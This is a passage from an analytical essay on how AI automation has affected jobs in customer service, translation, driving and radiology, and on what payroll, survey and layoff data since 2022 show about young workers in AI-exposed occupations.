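Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In 2025 it announced that a voice bot would let it cut 45 jobs. Its union objected that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts.

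A company that cuts too many customer service agents can hire some back or train new ones within weeks, whereas a hospital that lost its radiologists would wait years for replacements. I therefore expect more premature automation in customer service than in medicine, and more reversals. I don't think either the cuts or the rehiring will be a good guide to whether the work is eventually automated.

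Customers usually notice when an answer hasn't solved their problem, but not always. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and awarded him about C$800. The liability was clear and the sum was small, so the ruling gave airlines little reason to have a person read every reply.

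Automation may explain some of the recent fall in the number of American customer service representatives, but companies also send this work abroad.

### Translation

Translation is easy to separate from other work because it takes in one text and produces another. Checking a translation is harder than it looks, because a buyer who can't read the target language can't tell a good translation from one that is fluent but wrong, and has to pay someone who can.

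As a result, translation has two markets. People who want to understand a foreign web page or hotel review use machine translation unchecked, and an occasional serious mistake does them little harm. For a contract or the instructions on a medicine, buyers usually pay a translator to correct the machine's draft, which the trade calls post-editing.

Post-editing still employs a translator but can reduce their pay, because it usually earns less per word than translating from scratch. If the rate falls by 40 per cent and the translator works twice as fast, hourly pay rises by 20 per cent. If the draft is poor and the translator works only 30 per cent faster, hourly pay falls by 22 per cent. The translator also needs to find more text to work on, which is difficult if clients are leaving the easy texts to the machine.

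In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members, and 36 per cent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI. Translators with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Carl Frey, who co-wrote the 47 per cent forecast, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes have better evidence on jobs. They compared American local labour markets from 2010 to 2023 and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more translator jobs.

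The occupation grew for much of that period and shrank only later, so displacement can go on for years while the number of workers rises.

### Why driving was automated before scan reading

| Work | Cost of one error | Cost of checking each case | Who is liable | How separable the task is | Autonomous by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Very high | As much as driving | The operator, explicitly at Waymo | Very | Yes, in chosen areas |
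| Driving a truck | Very high | As much as driving | Operator or manufacturer, case by case | Fairly, on highways | On a few routes |
| Moderating posts | Low for the platform, sometimes high for others | Low per post, huge in total | The platform, with broad legal protection | Very | Mostly, with people for appeals |
| Customer service | Usually low | Close to the cost of answering | The company | Very for routine questions, poorly for disputes | Mostly, for routine questions |
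| Translation | Low for casual reading, high for contracts | Needs a reader of both languages | Whoever supplies or uses the text | Very | Yes for casual reading, seldom for contracts |
| Reading medical scans | High | Close to the cost of reading | Usually the doctor who signs | Fairly | Rarely |

Errors can do serious harm in both driving and reading medical scans, so the harm from errors alone doesn't explain why some taxis already drive themselves. The two jobs differ in several other ways, including the cost of checking, which people tend to overlook. A safety driver has to stay in the car for the whole trip and costs as much as an ordinary driver. IIHS adds that the monotony of supervising makes people inattentive. A translation agency can profit from a machine that still needs checking, but a taxi company saves no wages until it can remove the safety driver, so it has a strong reason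 to aim for full autonomy from the start.

A self-driving car company also has to show that its cars are safe, which is unusually easy because crashes are obvious at once and there is a human crash rate for comparison. By the rule of three, a company whose cars drove 800,000 miles without an injury crash could be 95 per cent confident that their injury-crash rate was below the average human rate that Waymo uses. Waymo's fleet drove that far in about a day and a half in February 2026. At that pace, it would take less than a month to drive the roughly 14 million miles needed for serious injuries, and more than a year to drive the roughly 250 million needed for deaths. By contrast, a cancer missed on a scan may take a year or two to appear, and somebody then has to connect it to the old scan.

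I find having a single liable operator a weaker explanation. It helps injured people and probably reassures regulators. But Digital Diagnostics also promises to pay for its eye-screening software's mistakes, and autonomous reading still hasn't spread through the rest of medicine. Tesla started a robotaxi service without making Waymo's commitment to accept liability. Accepting liability seems neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for making work autonomous, though it may well matter for expanding to thousands of cars.

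Driverless trucks are years behind, even though their crashes are just as visible and a fleet can have one liable operator. By 2024, 35 American jurisdictions already allowed testing of driverless heavy trucks, according to California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), so law isn't the main reason. A more likely reason is that a loaded truck at highway speed does more damage and can't stop as easily when the software's confidence is low. The harm an error can do still matters, then, but perhaps mainly because it increases how much proof a company needs before it removes the driver.

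Permits also matter, because a state can license a robotaxi company on evidence about its cars, while England's radiation rules require a qualified person however good the software is. Alphabet could also afford to wait more than a decade for a return. With so few cases, I can't separate the effect of measurable safety from the effect of having an owner that could wait that long.

### What companies deploy and disclose

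A company judged each of these systems good enough to launch. Projects that failed in testing mostly leave no public record, so a list of working systems makes autonomy look easier than it is. Waymo's crash rate comes from its own cars, on streets it selected, in cities that had little snow. It doesn't show how safe those cars would be in a Minnesota winter, or how safe another company's software is.

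Companies also decide much of what outsiders can measure. They must report crashes to the federal government, but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, and without mileage for most of them it can compare only the mix of crash types. Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 15 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to March 2026, or about one per 53,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, but because Tesla blacks out its crash descriptions, outsiders can't tell how many of the 15 were scrapes.

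Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and four other companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often remote staff help their cars. The figures for Waymo in California exist because a state regulator collects them.

There is less information on office work. Klarna chose which results to announce while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Meta doesn't have to say how many moderators it would need without the software. A company that replaces its support staff, or hires them back, without announcing it may never appear in any account of automation.

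Automated driving should become easier to study. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require every company with a permit to report its total miles, its crashes and the times its vehicles get stuck, so researchers may soon be able to calculate per-mile rates of both for Waymo's competitors there.

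## What employment data show since 2022

Payroll and tax records cover companies' workers regardless of what the companies choose to announce about automation. Researchers have used these records to look for AI's effect on jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found no large overall loss of jobs, but the number of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

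### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It covers firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. The most exposed group includes accountants, customer service representatives and software developers, and the least exposed includes plumbers and home health aides.

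From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, at 89 per cent of its November 2022 level rather than 110. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

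The split by age is clear among software developers. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20 per cent since late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, reports modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. The pattern is much the same in customer service.

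Firms shrank their young workforce mostly by hiring less rather than by dismissing people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed group as in the least exposed one. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and 30 of them leave or are promoted each year. If it hires 24 replacements instead of 30, it has 6 per cent fewer juniors after a year without laying anyone off.

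The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified these occupations using Anthropic's data on Claude use, which separate conversations that delegate a task from those in which the user works on it with the model. In occupations with a lot of delegation, young people's employment fell, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising. Pay hardly changed in either case, although the records exclude bonuses and shares.

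### The same fall in Denmark

Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, examined more directly whether people and workplaces that use AI chatbots have fared differently from similar ones that don't. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, such as accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared how these had changed for users and non-users since ChatGPT's release.

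The differences were close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided a tool and training, 93 per cent of workers had tried chatbots and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

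Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use neither cut more young workers nor hired fewer of them than other workplaces did. If AI had caused the decline, one would expect larger cuts at the firms using it.

That is a serious objection to blaming AI, but comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss two ways AI could reduce hiring. A firm that doesn't use AI may still hire fewer graduates because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, or because its customers now do the work themselves with a chatbot. The records also stop at the end of 2024, before agents came into wide use.

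The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the American declines become statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, so the two studies could disagree over only about a year of data.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

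Other things besides AI changed for young office workers around 2022. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back, and a tax change stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to hire beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25, after adjusting for each rival cause:

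| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Suitability for working from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote advertisements together | −8.0 points |

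Higher interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. The occupations hurt most by rising rates tend to be in fields like construction, which have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how higher rates affected technology companies.

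Over-hiring in technology is no better an explanation for the gap. When the researchers left out all computer occupations, the gap was essentially unchanged, and when they left out technology firms, it was only slightly smaller. These results also count against the tax change as an explanation. Exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since fallen by about 30. They were back to their 2018–19 position by November 2022, so roughly 17 points of the fall came after the pandemic gains had disappeared.

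Another possibility is that employers were hiring fewer people overall, which hurts those just starting work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

The researchers have the most trouble ruling out education as an explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers might have become warier of new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers answer that education may be part of how AI affects work, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they are trying to measure. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the data can't show which is correct.

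The size of the fall may not hold nationwide. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and, by design, leaves out new ones, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at start-ups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

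AI probably explains part of the fall since 2024, because it fits the pattern by age and type of use better than the other explanations do. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of the fall it caused.

### Why whole occupations look stable

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the *occupational mix*, the share of all workers in each occupation. Large-scale automation by AI should shrink the share of workers in the occupations most at risk. The researchers describe a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, in an article for Brookings. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this began before AI was widespread, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025).

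Employment among young workers could fall steeply and hardly change the occupational mix, because there are so few of them. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the ADP records in November 2022. About 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so young workers in those groups were around 4 per cent of all workers. An 11 per cent fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than half a per cent.

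Unemployment figures can miss the same people. Brookings describes a 2025 analysis in which Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. But American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed accountant or programmer. If firms respond to AI by not hiring beginners, unemployment rates by occupation will miss much of the effect.

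### Average exposure and concentrated exposure

An occupation may not shrink even when AI reduces demand for some of its tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied this using résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI applications at each firm, used language models to extract what those applications did, and matched the applications to the tasks of the firm's other workers. When a task became more exposed to AI, the firm's advertisements mentioned the related skills less often.

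For whole occupations, they separated average exposure from how concentrated that exposure is in particular tasks, which an ordinary exposure score combines. Suppose two jobs each have ten equal tasks. In one, software does four of the tasks completely. In the other, it does 40 per cent of every task. Average exposure is 40 per cent in both, but it is concentrated only in the first, where the worker can spend the time saved on the six tasks the software can't do. A program that files expense reports is closer to the first case, and a chatbot that does part of every customer service task is closer to the second.

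A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years, while a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5 per cent. An occupation with both rises would lose 7 or 8 per cent of its share, about half the loss from higher average exposure alone. This is good evidence for the bundle model, in which a worker who loses some tasks becomes more valuable at the rest.

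Firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people, which offset much of the remaining job losses. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2 per cent of their share of employment over five years. Food preparation also lost share, though AI does little of that work, because restaurants and canteens rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

Successful firms may be more likely to buy AI, so Hampole and colleagues used differences in which universities firms had traditionally hired from. Some of those universities happened to start producing many more AI graduates, which made AI cheaper to adopt for the firms that hired there, for reasons unrelated to the firms' prospects. This makes the study stronger evidence of cause than the ADP figures. But it almost entirely covers the years before generative AI. Language models can do a little of nearly every office task,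 so exposure may now be less concentrated than when firms built a separate program for each job.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, bringing the number attributed to AI from January to November to 142,393, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 21 per cent of all cuts announced in those 11 months, and equal to roughly one American job in 1,100.

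The November figure was more than 16 times October's. AI's capabilities did not change that much in a month, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large employers announce their plans. One such employer, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, intends to cut its product-supply staff by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 through automation. The count includes a plan like that as soon as it is announced, though most of the jobs will go years later, if at all. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for instance, withdrew its 45 cuts within weeks.

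Employers also have reasons to give misleading explanations for job cuts. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that fears a public backlash may not mention AI. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labour data did not support blaming AI for the cuts. It also reported that Challenger and the data company Lightcast sensibly suggest checking whether the employer's plan names the work that AI will change.

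The trend in job cuts blamed on AI deserves more attention than the totals. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), total announced cuts fell 41 per cent from the same months of 2025, while those blamed on AI rose 160 per cent. Consumer-product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI as a reason for cuts. Some employers may blame AI because it is fashionable, but a 2026 study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, offers some independent support. It found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among workers with degrees who were exposed to AI.

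The count can understate AI's total effect as well as overstate it. It would leave out the beginners whom firms decided not to hire, and most of the decline in the ADP records came from reduced hiring.

### Amodei's forecast and the 2026 panel

Dario Amodei, who in 2025 forecast the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, also said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, or between 2026 and 2030. American unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when they had been expected to add 90,000, but one month of job losses is far less severe than what Amodei described.

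Amodei's forecast can come true by 2030 only if employment falls several times faster than it has recently. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 per cent lower in July 2026 than a year before, after 34 straight months of decline. At that rate, it would take about 23 years to halve. AI has improved quickly enough that a faster decline can't be dismissed, and firms may respond late and all at once if several tasks become worth automating together.

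Amodei's forecast depends on the same four claims as "stop training radiologists". He has good evidence for the first, since AI models beat people on tests of many office tasks. The second, that AI can do the work without help, is only partly established. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them to do unaided. The forecast assumes the other two claims, that these tasks will leave entry-level jobs and that employment will then fall. Employment would fall only if customers didn't buy much more of the work when it became cheaper.

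The unemployment forecast also assumes that many of the displaced workers would not find other jobs. Suppose that 20 million of America's roughly 170 million workers have entry-level office jobs (an invented figure) and half of those jobs disappear. Unemployment would rise from 4 to about 10 per cent if none of the 10 million people found other work, but only to about 7 per cent if half of them did. Amodei runs a company that builds these models, so he is well placed to judge what they will be able to do. Hinton was also well placed to judge the technology, but he was wrong about the parts of his forecast that depended on hospitals.

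In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

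Amodei and the panel could both be right, because the panel's dates concern only the first claim. The panel forecast a level of performance, which implies nothing definite about autonomous operation or employment. The word "every" also makes the date later, because it depends on the hardest occupation. AI could surpass the best professionals in nine tenths of office occupations by 2030 and still not reach the milestone until 2050. And an employer can replace a beginner with software that is far worse than a professional at the 90th percentile.

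### Is radiology a fair guide to other occupations?

Like radiology, most occupations involve several kinds of task. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, used a language model to estimate how people in each occupation divide their time among 38 kinds of task. A single kind took up more than half the time in only 2 per cent of occupations. Forecasters who treat an occupation as one task, as Hinton treated radiology, will therefore nearly always be wrong about the work it involves.

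A job can survive in this way and still become worse for some of the people who do it. In Freund and Mann's projections, once software takes over information processing, the office workers who are best at it leave for other occupations and earn less, while colleagues who are better with customers stay and earn more.

Radiology's protections are much less typical. Software developers and customer service agents need no licence, and their employers can usually tolerate or fix a mistake. Junior developers also have no shortage like the one in radiology to protect them, and an employer who needs fewer of them can stop hiring the same week.

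Workers in occupations that don't require a license can also face new competitors. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, most of all into IT support and office work, where employers don't require formal qualifications. This is good for the people who move, whose earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers', but it may be less good for people already in those occupations. Chatbot users can't move into radiology this way because it requires medical school and a residency.

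Occupations that are highly exposed to AI but lack these protections have mostly not shrunk so far, which suggests that the protections are not the only reason radiologists kept their jobs. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was still growing slowly up to June 2026, and developers over 35 were doing well. On this evidence, radiology has been a reasonable guide to what happens to experienced workers, with or without a licence, but a poor one for beginners. The Chicago Fed audit, whose figures end in 2024, could not show this difference because it counted workers of all ages together.

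Comparing licensed and unlicensed occupations with similar exposure would be a better test. Lawyers and family doctors, who must be licensed, are in the second most exposed fifth of occupations, close to paralegals and programmers in the first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, remote work and interest rates, but not for licensing. A better test would also measure experience by years since qualifying instead of by age. The researchers found the large fall among workers aged 22 to 25, a group that contains no radiologists because American radiologists are usually past 30 when they finish training.
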